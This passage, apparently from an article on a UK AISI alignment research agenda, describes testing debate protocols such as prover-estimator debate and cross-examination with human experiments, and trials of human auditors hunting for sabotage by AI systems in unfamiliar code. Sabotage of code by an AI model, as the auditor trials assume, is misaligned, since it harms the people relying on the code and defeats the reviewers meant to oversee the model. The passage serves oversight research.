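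The most useful proposals would use experiments with people to test the assumptions behind a proof. Prover-estimator debate, for example, depends on stability, which theorists may be unable to prove. UK AISI suggests making small changes in experiments with people and seeing how much the results change. It also wants people to try out the whole protocol, which nobody had done when it set the agenda. Some protocols will be hard to test this way. Cross-examination relies on saved copies of a debater's earlier state, which can't be made for a human debater.

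Other proposed trials would study auditors who look for sabotage by AI systems, often in code they have never seen before. Researchers would compare ways of organising the work by cost and by how much sabotage the auditors catch. A safety case could use these figures directly, but companies that rely on human reviewers mostly don't have them.

The strand assumes that every output has a true quality that someone could in principle discover. This assumption suits computer code better than disputes about values. The strand also focuses on individuals and small groups of raters, so research on organisations and power would need other funding.

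Irving is prepared for all the project's bets to fail. He thinks good evidence that alignment is very hard would still be worth having, because governments and companies could use it to decide what to deploy and how much time they need.
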